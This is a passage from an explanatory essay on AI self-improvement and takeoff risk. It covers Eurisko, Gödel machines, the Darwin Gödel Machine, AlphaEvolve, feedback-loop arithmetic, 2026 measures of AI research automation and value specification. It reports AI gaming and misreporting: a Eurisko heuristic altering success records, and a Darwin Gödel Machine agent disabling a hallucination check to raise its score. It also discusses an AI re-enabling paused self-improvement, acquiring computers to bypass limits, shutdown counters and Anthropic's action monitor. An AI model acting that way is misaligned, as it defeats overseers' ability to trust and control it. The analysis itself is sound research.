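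Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent because the heuristics could alter all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another odd heuristic classed all machine-written heuristics as terrible and marked them for deletion, but by luck it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

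At each step Eurisko examined scores and records of past success. It had no separate way to check whether a high score still meant that a heuristic was useful, so Lenat checked this himself by reading the code. This worked because the heuristics Eurisko wrote were short and few enough for one person to read.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, and about 200 were interesting. These included eleven valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons reported some novel chip designs and design rules from three experiments. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search went well only after Gibbons, the human expert, switched it from the movement of individual charges to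 a higher level of description.

Lenat traced much of the difficulty to the way he had written the heuristics. In the early versions, each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, and either could contain more than a page of code. A small random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. AM did not have this problem because many useful mathematical ideas are very short in Lisp, so a nearly blind search often finds them. Lenat spent six years dividing the heuristics into more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. After that, changes produced sensible variants much more often, and Eurisko began to propose new kinds of slot itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

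Eurisko could rewrite its heuristics with some success only because a person had first found a language in which small changes usually made sense. Whenever it reached the limits of that language, it needed a better one. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg, Eurisko also needed people to enter many concepts and starting heuristics for every new field. They say this limitation led Lenat to his next project, Cyc, an attempt to enter a vast stock of common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

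It is hard to tell which of these explanations matters most, because few people tried to separate them. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. He also credited Lenat for going back to explain AM's problems, which he thought was unusual. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure for the field because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

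Eurisko shows that a program built by trial and error can improve some of its own methods, and that the improvement can gradually stop. It doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted that the improvement would stop.

### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that uses proof in place of trial. It has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world, and may be quite poor at it at first, while the other searches for proofs. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

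The program starts with a list of axioms, statements that it takes to be true. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its environment, and its utility function, which is a formal statement of its goal. In Schmidhuber's main example, the utility is the expected total of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

*u* = *E*[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward that arrives at time *t*, and *E* means the average over everything that might happen. The machine looks for a replacement program together with a proof of one particular kind of statement:

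*u*(switch to the replacement now) > *u*(keep the current program)

When it finds such a proof, it makes the switch. The replacement can change any part of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

Schmidhuber's main theorem shows that the machine will not settle for the first small improvement it finds and miss a better one, provided that the axioms don't contradict each other. Keeping the current program means continuing to search, so its utility already includes the value of anything better that the search would find later. If waiting were the better choice, the claim that switching is better would be false, and the machine could not prove it. The utility of switching also includes the effects of every later change that the new program will make, so a single proof covers the whole chain of later rewrites, as far as the machine can foresee it.

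The same requirement protects the goal, because the machine can change its utility function only if it first proves that the change is an improvement by its present utility function. Schmidhuber argued that the machine could not adopt a bogus function that promises huge rewards for nothing, because the old function would give the change no value. In Eurisko, by contrast, H59 could alter the records without meeting any earlier standard.

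### Why nobody has built a useful one

A proof search can take an extremely long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries short proof-generating programs and assigns each program *w* of length *l* a probability *P*(*w*) = *K*^(−*l*), where *K* is the number of possible instructions, so longer programs are less probable. In each phase *i*, it runs every sufficiently probable program for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps. If a program *w* can find the proof in *f* steps, the search takes at most a small multiple of *f*/*P*(*w*) steps.

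In theoretical computer science this counts as optimal, because 1/*P*(*w*) stays the same however hard the problem becomes, but it can be a huge number. Suppose there are 50 possible instructions and the shortest program that finds the proof is 20 instructions long. Then 1/*P*(*w*) is 50^20, or about 10^34. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 300 million years to perform that many steps. Schmidhuber expected the machine to reduce this delay by speeding up its own proof searcher, and he gave examples of changes that might be easy to prove useful, such as doubling the speed of a frequently used subroutine. This could help a great deal later, but the machine has to find the first such proof with the slow searcher. He ended the paper without solving the practical problem of which theorems to supply at the start so that the machine needn't prove them from scratch.

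The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, and most improvements that programmers care about are of this kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming assistant that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool seems likely to help, but a tool designed for one set-up may confuse the assistant in another, depending on how the assistant's language model was trained. Nobody has axioms from which to prove whether it will help. As the previous section described, people can't yet predict from theory what a trained network will do, so there is very little basis for a proof about a program that contains one. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had found a feasible version of the idea until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the recent systems it describes rely on tests.

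Even a Gödel machine that worked would leave two things unexamined. It takes the axioms about the environment as given, so if they are false, a valid proof can recommend a harmful change. It also takes its utility function as given. Schmidhuber pointed out that in some environments the machine gets the most reward by becoming stupid. If the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever, as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would be a provable improvement by the machine's own standard. So the design offers goal stability, at least on paper, but no help with value specification. (Proving that goals will last has difficulties of its own when a system has to trust a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.)

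### Dropping the proof

Before he designed the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber had already worked on programs that modified themselves without proofs. One of his methods, the success-story algorithm, periodically pauses and undoes any self-modification that was not followed by a higher rate of reward. It has the advantage that people can run it, but he considered it much weaker in theory than proof, because it measures changes only after making them and doesn't necessarily favour the best ones.

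The Darwin Gödel Machine makes the same trade with modern language models. It improves coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. An agent consists of the model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that supplies the model's instructions, tools and way of working. Since the scaffold is itself code, the agent can improve it.

Zhang and colleagues began with a single simple agent that had two tools, one to run commands and one to edit files. Each round had four steps.

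1. The system selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores make an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many working offspring makes it less likely, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
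4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems. If it still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive matters because a version that scores worse can lead to a better one. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, and a procedure that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent. That run took about two weeks. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mundane, and human programmers had made similar ones to other agents. The agents learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, to replace a specific piece of text, and to make several attempts at a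 problem and have a model select the best one. The best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people.

The Polyglot result shows a weakness of selection by score. During the run, the system tested agents on at most 50 Polyglot problems, and the best agent scored 38% on those. It scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. Such a drop is expected, because the top agent in a small test is often partly lucky. The best agent still beat the starting agent by more than 16 points on the full benchmark, which is a substantial gain.

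Two comparisons support the claim that self-improvement contributed to the gains. In the first, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write all the changes, so later agents got better at the test problems but the agent doing the rewriting did not. Progress soon slowed. In the second, they removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, and a bad change then made further improvement harder. Both versions ended up performing worse than the full system. The first comparison is more relevant to premise 2 because it suggests that the better agents were also better at making improvements, though it does not show that improvement accelerates.

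At each step the Darwin Gödel Machine checks the new agent's test score and whether it can still edit code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a change that raises the score might also introduce a security hole or unwanted behaviour, and that the problem could grow over successive generations if the tests don't measure it. They ran everything in an isolated environment, set time limits and kept a record of every change, and they found no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents. But when they used the method to reduce language models' tendency to make things up, one agent achieved a high score by disabling the check instead of fixing the fault.

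They also suggested that a system might need an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest and halt it, which is close to what Lenat had done after H59. In their own experiments, the agents could not modify the code that selected parents and maintained the archive.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and that this has brought gains in several fields. Lenat's attempts to have Eurisko edit its own control code produced only bugs. Language models write far better code than Eurisko produced through random changes, which probably explains much of the difference.

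*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects agents for further modification using a measure that covers a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. This addresses the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that the agent best at solving test problems is also the best one to build on. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, so it has no separate period of evolution before people use it. These changes affect how the search proceeds, but the systems still measure success by performance on tasks.

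### Changing the scaffold and changing the model

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved only the scaffold of its agents. Each agent called a commercial language model whose weights stayed fixed. The agents in the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was an old model by 2026.

Swapping in a different model shows how much a scaffold matters. On a set of 200 problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, although the scaffold had evolved with the older model. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 23% to 33%. The newer Claude model could evidently do far more than the original scaffold had let it. These results are good evidence that the improvements weren't tricks tailored to one model. They also suggest a limit, because a scaffold can only make better use of abilities a model already has. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit,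 and leave to future work a system that would rewrite its own training program and produce a new model.

Eurisko had no such division. Most of its capability came from its heuristics, so rewriting them changed its core. The modern systems have a much more capable core, but they mostly don't modify it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, came a little closer to improving the model it runs on. People give it a program to improve and an automatic way to score the results. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code, the scoring program runs each version, and an evolutionary procedure selects which versions to build on. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to the machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a better way to break up a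 large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which made that operation 23% faster and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, has made Gemini slightly faster to train, a real but small instance of AI improving the production of AI. The gap between the 23% speedup and the 1% saving implies that the operation accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1%, and AlphaEvolve may not keep finding savings of that size.

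AlphaEvolve checks code for whatever its scoring program measures, such as speed and correct output. For a multiplication routine, those measures cover nearly everything anyone cares about, and engineers can also read the code before they use it. The score doesn't measure the goals of the model being trained, but that does little harm here because a faster way of doing the same multiplication barely changes what the model learns.

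The omission would matter much more in a system that changed what the model learns, for example by selecting its training data or changing what training rewards. Each round would then repeat the search described in the previous section, in which gradient descent finds a method that nobody specified. People can read a new scaffold line by line, as Lenat read Eurisko's heuristics every morning, but they can't read a new set of weights that way. A benchmark could show that the new model solved more problems than the old one, but checking whether it had kept the same goals would require a test for goals, which none of these systems includes.

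## Whether a takeoff could begin by accident

Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that Lenat took a real, though tiny, risk when he first switched on Eurisko. Yudkowsky knew that the program had stalled, but he argued that Lenat could not have known beforehand that it would. Eurisko was a new kind of system, and nobody had shown that its self-improvements had to run out. If they had continued, nothing in its design would have guided what it did next. In Yudkowsky's words, "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff".

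Yudkowsky compared Eurisko with a worry from the Manhattan Project. Some physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and perhaps set the whole atmosphere alight. Yudkowsky wrote that before the first test the probability of this was "allegedly" three in a million. In 1946, a year after the test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller reported that hot air would always lose more energy as radiation than fusing nitrogen would release. Yudkowsky took this as definitive proof, but the physicists were more cautious and recommended further work.

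The physicists knew which two quantities to compare. Nobody has worked out a similar balance for Eurisko, so the only evidence is the record of what it did. That record suggests it was far from a takeoff, since it depended so heavily on Lenat's help. But Yudkowsky was complaining that nobody had asked whether a takeoff was possible. As far as he knew, no one had ever regarded Eurisko as even a remote risk.

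### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky's remedy was a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that starts improving unusually fast holds back until its programmers catch up. He thought this necessary because the threshold for a takeoff depends only on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own code, not on the quality of its goals. Slow progress in AI doesn't help by itself, because computers get faster in the meantime, so a takeoff could start at a lower level of intelligence and go faster.

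For a primitive program like Eurisko, he proposed a counter that goes up by one whenever the program creates a heuristic, improves one or makes a discovery. If the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day and then makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it should page the programmers and shut itself down. The program checks the counter at every improvement, since a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

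A less drastic version counts only improvements that no programmer has approved. The program stops improving itself when the count reaches 50,000 but keeps running, and it shuts down only if the count still reaches 51,000. The programmers could take a two-week holiday without setting off the alarm, because the program ordinarily makes only 14,000 improvements in that time.

Yudkowsky called the counter a makeshift. It would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few very good improvements, or one that ended before the 50,000th improvement. The program might also mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. A more mature AI might notice that something had switched off its self-improvement and try to switch it back on. Yudkowsky therefore wanted such a system to accept the pause as part of its own goals, because too much growth without outside guidance could lead it astray. So the counter works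 only on simple systems, and a system clever enough to get around it already needs well-designed goals. Still, the counter takes almost no effort to add, and Yudkowsky recommended it for every self-improving program.

### How small steps can cross a threshold

The need for such an alarm depends on how much each improvement helps produce further ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed the multiplication factor *k* from Fermi's reactor, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. He offered it as a simple process to start from and warned readers not to treat it as an argument by analogy.

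Suppose that each unit of improvement to an AI makes *k* further units possible. One initial unit leads to *k* units in the next round, *k*² in the round after that, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

This comes to 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Suppose builders raise *k* by a tenth at a time. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 2 to 2.5, which would alarm nobody. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises it from 5 to 10, and the builders may simply be pleased. Going from 0.9 to 1 is a step of the same size, but it removes the limit on the total.

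The builders may not notice even then, because near the threshold the consequences take a long time to appear. The table shows the cumulative improvement from one initial unit, including that unit.

| *k* | After 10 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 99 |
| 1 | 10 | 500 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | about 14,400 |

After ten rounds, a system that will fizzle out (*k* = 0.99) looks almost the same as one that won't (*k* = 1.01).

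Small steps are much less risky for someone who knows the formula. The reciprocal of the total is 1 − *k*, so its graph falls in a straight line as *k* rises and reaches zero at the threshold. Reactor operators use this kind of graph to predict the critical point. So builders could cross the threshold by accident only if they couldn't measure the totals or if *k* moved in jumps. Both are plausible for AI, because researchers have no agreed unit of improvement and one good idea might take *k* from 0.7 to 1.1.

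The speed of growth also depends on how long each round lasts. In Fermi's pile, about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes. If the other neutrons alone had given the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The length of a round varies enormously in AI, from about four hours for the Darwin Gödel Machine to months for a new model. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, worked out how this delay affects a feedback loop. His equivalent of *k* is a reproduction number *R*, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If an improvement takes a time *τ* to lead to better research, then even with unlimited research effort the growth rate approaches only ln(*R*)/*τ*. With *R* at 2 and a delay of six months, an improvement's effect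 can double at most every six months. That would be startlingly fast, but far slower than a hard takeoff over weeks or hours, which would need much shorter rounds or a far larger *R*.

### Why *k* would change

The formula treats *k* as a constant, but there are good reasons to expect it to change. Yudkowsky set out the case for a falling *k* under the name "intelligence fizzle". On this view, the easy discoveries are made first, and the return on an amount of work *w* grows only as the logarithm of *w*. A million units of work would then return 13.8 units, the natural logarithm of a million. An AI that put those 13.8 units back into the work would gain practically nothing, because the logarithm of 1,000,013.8 is still about 13.8.

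Another reason is that AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider training that consists of two necessary processes. If both use the same amount of compute and AI reduces one to zero, the total falls by half, and any further savings must come from the other process. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

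A falling *k* limits growth even if *k* starts above the threshold. Suppose it begins at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 each round. Each round's improvement is larger than the last for four rounds, then levels off and shrinks toward zero, and the total is about 15 units. Whether that is a modest advance or a catastrophe depends on how large a unit is, which the model doesn't specify.

Yudkowsky expected the opposite, at least for a while. Natural selection could not use *Homo erectus* to plan the next mutation, but an AI could immediately use each gain to search for more. He also argued from the fossil record that greater intelligence did not become drastically harder to reach, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken for the step before. He admitted that this was a heavy simplification. Evolution's difficulties also needn't be the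 same as an engineer's, although he thought it would be strange if engineers could build an equivalent of *Homo erectus* and then struggle with the short remaining distance.

Yudkowsky's argument that a takeoff could begin by accident compares two searches, natural selection and human AI research. Natural selection produced people after something like 10^30 to 10^40 organisms, with no foresight. Human engineers have far more insight, but by 2013 they had worked on AI for about sixty years and made far fewer attempts. A huge range of possible programs lies between the two, cleverer than evolution and more tireless than people, and nobody knows which of them would take off. Yudkowsky reasoned that because researchers push into this range all the time without a takeoff, the chance that the next step causes one is much less than half. He thought it much more likely that some step would cause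 one over the following decades.

He also described how this could be wrong. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice, and AI might likewise contribute very little to its own design until it could do real computer science. The record since then fits this possibility fairly well. The systems that now contribute to AI research are good programmers, and no much weaker program has kept improving itself for long. An unsuspected takeoff from something as simple as Eurisko looks less likely now than it could have in 2001.

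### Would there be a warning?

Robin Hanson objects that improvement comes from many contributors, so no single program can get far ahead of the rest. In Yudkowsky's summary, which he noted Hanson had not confirmed, no agent in the world economy contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and this doesn't change when some of the agents are machines. Similarly, even if knowledge breeds knowledge, the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because its discoveries spread and others catch up.

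Yudkowsky replied that discoveries only spread to those who can use them. He said early humans advanced beyond chimpanzees because the genes behind their improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, and that AI projects in 2013 used such different designs that they could trade very little with one another. He also argued that a large enough return on improvement would favour a single winner whatever the other conditions. If some trick gave its finder overwhelming technology within five seconds, no rival would happen to discover it in the same five seconds. But he granted that open-source chess programs had progressed faster by sharing algorithms, and said this had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

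Hanson has turned out to be closer to the truth about the similarity of designs, since the leading language models are all variations on the transformer. But sharing between laboratories doesn't rule out a takeoff. Burtsev showed that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together when none of them has passed it alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.6 further units there and 0.5 at the other. In isolation, improvement at each laboratory would die out. Together, one unit at each leads to 1.1 units at each in the next round, and the total grows without limit. A company that measured only its own feedback loop would find 0.6 and could wrongly conclude that no takeoff would occur.

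Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone has an AI that is superb at improving AI, someone will have one that is fairly good at it. He argued that this weaker AI will already have sped up research and changed the economy by the time the stronger one arrives. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within a single year. He didn't accept early humans as a counterexample, because evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, while AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage.

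Weaker versions did come first. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both improve AI a little, and neither has led to runaway improvement. Christiano's economic test remains open, since the world economy is growing at a few percent a year and would take more than twenty years to double. A takeoff might also begin with little sign of it in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for most other work. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore get much better at tasks with quick automatic checks, such as making code run faster, while offices and factories hardly changed.

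Even a visible warning may be hard to interpret. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 for a while and falls back well before the AI reaches human level. There is no obvious takeoff, yet human-level AI arrives after 12.9 years instead of 24. He chose the parameters for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but the simulation shows that the reproduction number can pass 1 before any acceleration is obvious. A laboratory can also make very fast progress with a reproduction number below 1 by spending more money and hiring more people.

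Sebastian Benthall, in a 2017 paper called *Don't Fear the Reaper*, put the obstacle outside the program. He modelled an agent that learns by updating probabilities, and argued that its power to predict the world depends on its data and its hardware as well as on its code. Rewriting the code can therefore achieve only so much. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how hardware might matter, in which *A* stands for the efficiency of the algorithms, *T* for the computing power used in training, and

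capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, to a million, adds nothing, because the better algorithms need more computing power than anyone has.

Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of objection in 2013. He argued that a capable agent facing an obstacle would look for ways around it, such as buying or stealing time on other people's computers, whereas a pile of uranium doesn't try to push out an absorbing rod. This is a fair reply for an AI that already plans and acts in the world, but it doesn't help explain how a program without those abilities could gain them by accident.

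Companies already work around such obstacles on behalf of their AI. Better models bring in money that pays for more chips, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as a separate feedback loop. This loop is slower than rewriting software, and people can block it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

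### Measuring the loop in 2026

Anthropic publishes a prototype R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's own research AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

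The share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude leads has risen too steeply to dismiss. The 26% level is hard to interpret, though, because Anthropic rated its own work from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky.

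A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in its speed of progress, which could be consistent with the index. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest went at its old speed, the whole would go only about 35% faster. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the overall gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this happening at Anthropic, where human review of code became the new constraint once Claude was writing so much of it.

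Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey the report relied on. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before research became fully automated.

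Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate directly whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Better algorithms raise the index, a higher index makes research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or chips, if a full trip round this loop returns more than it started with:

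(return to research) × (extra research productivity per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, using data on how the index rises with computing power. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

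They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Passing the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

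The true figure may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain works out to about 4% a point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. In one of the estimates they list, algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to around 7%, below their 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the value for the newest models could be higher. "Not yet" is therefore a reasonable but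 uncertain reading of the evidence.

Forecasts disagree. In August 2025, METR asked for the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI would not necessarily start an accelerating loop, because fully automatic research could still slow down if each generation is harder to improve than the last.

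### What remains accidental

Yudkowsky's worry about Eurisko was that a takeoff might begin in a project whose author had never considered one. That is hard to imagine at a leading laboratory today. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has publicly described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep control of the direction, or AI improves itself fully. The company considers a stall unlikely and believes it is on the second path.

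A laboratory that knows a threshold exists can still cross it by accident. The crossing would show up in the effect of better AI on research, but Cunningham and colleagues write that they have almost no evidence about that effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes that evidence as patchy and voluntary, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. If the threshold depends on the industry as a whole, as in Burtsev's model, no single company could find it in its own records.

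Mint reports that Anthropic monitors its AI agents, about 30,000 of which were running at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A separate system flagged some 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. As in controlled ascent, something can halt the system, but this monitoring checks for bad actions, while Yudkowsky's counter was supposed to go off when improvement got too far ahead of human review, even if each improvement looked fine.

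A laboratory could also start a takeoff on purpose and still produce a system with a goal it did not intend. This possibility matters more to the overall argument than an accidental takeoff does. The measures described above would not reveal this problem, because an automation index or an estimate of *k* would be the same whether the system's goals were good or bad. Premise 2 therefore requires only that people can reach the threshold, knowingly or not, before they have worked out what the system should aim for.

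## Why stating values may take longer than producing answers

Premise 3 begins with value specification, which means stating the goals a system ought to have. The argument works even if this task is possible, as long as it takes longer than building a machine that gives human-level answers. The machine would then be ready before its builders had a good goal to give it.

### A rescue that goes wrong

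In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The owner can set different chances of a reset for different outcomes. If time resets 99% of the time when a fair coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the final result will be tails 99 times out of 100. The pump doesn't understand English and has no wishes of its own.

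Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are outside in a wheelchair. You show the pump a photograph of her and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. You reach for the pump's emergency Regret Button, but the pump makes any future in which you press it extremely unlikely, so a burning beam falls on you first.

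You could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. You would have to add that she should be alive, unburned and not traumatised, and then say how much each of these matters compared with the life of the family dog or of another person. Yudkowsky likened the growing list to the stored sums in his parable *Artificial Addition*. People reject a plan because they foresee that it would kill her, without having such a list in their heads. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

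Yudkowsky used "complexity" to mean the length of the shortest description that captures every judgement you would make. He thought this length was finite but large. A long description is hard to write by hand, but it isn't necessarily hard to learn. For example, nobody can write down the rules for recognising a cat, but neural networks learn to recognise cats from pictures.

### Which omissions matter

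Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a long description of human values can't tolerate mistakes the way a photograph tolerates a few wrong pixels. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has done so. A third pursues everything people pursue but has no conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure this third mind was possible.

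Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that these are particular ways of being slightly wrong, since each removes one value completely and keeps the others. A mind that cared a little too much about music and too little about sport would do far less damage. People's values differ in this way all the time, and few would call a future shaped by a decent stranger worthless. Yudkowsky claimed only that there is more than one value whose omission alone would ruin everything, not that omitting any value would.

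Much depends on which mistakes a method tends to make. People who write goals by hand are likely to leave values out, because they forget to mention the ones they take most for granted. A system that learns from human examples probably gives more values slightly wrong weights but omits fewer of them, although it could miss one that rarely comes up in the examples.

Builders may also not need all of human morality. Yudkowsky has written more recently that by alignment he means only getting a superintelligence that doesn't kill everybody, not one that matches exact human values. A machine with a narrow job could lack most human values and still be safe if it reliably stopped when told. But *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, acknowledges that the less human a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they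 will apply in a new situation.

### Scoring answers and scoring values

As the addition experiments showed, people can train a system to do something they can't explain, provided they can recognise success. Success is easy to recognise in mathematics and programming, because a short program can compare a number with the right answer or run code against tests. Developers can therefore have a model attempt each problem many times, reward the attempts that pass, and repeat the process without anyone reading the results.

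No program can check whether a hospital's rule for allocating beds is fair. Developers have to ask people, who are slow, disagree with each other, and may not discover for years that they approved something harmful.

Human ratings can be used for training, but they record what people approve of, which can differ from what they value. Nate Soares of MIRI recalled a thought experiment that Yudkowsky had used to show this. An AI is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up to. The two coincide in ordinary cases, so to tell them apart, the AI constructs something that looks good to people but isn't. People give it a thumbs-up, and the AI concludes that approval was the goal. More ratings of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake.

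The contrast between answers and values is one of degree. Code can pass its tests and still contain a security hole, while some moral failures, such as helping a poisoner, are obvious. Technical measures of success can also go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists a program that paused a game to avoid losing and another that repeatedly touched a football to get credit for possession. But anyone who watched these programs could see that something was wrong and then correct the scoring.

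### Choosing the best of a thousand

Some arithmetic shows how much harm an imperfect measure does. Suppose each option has a true value *V*, but the builders see only a measure *M*, which equals *V* plus an error *X*. *V* and *X* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The builders generate 1,000 options and take the one with the highest *M*.

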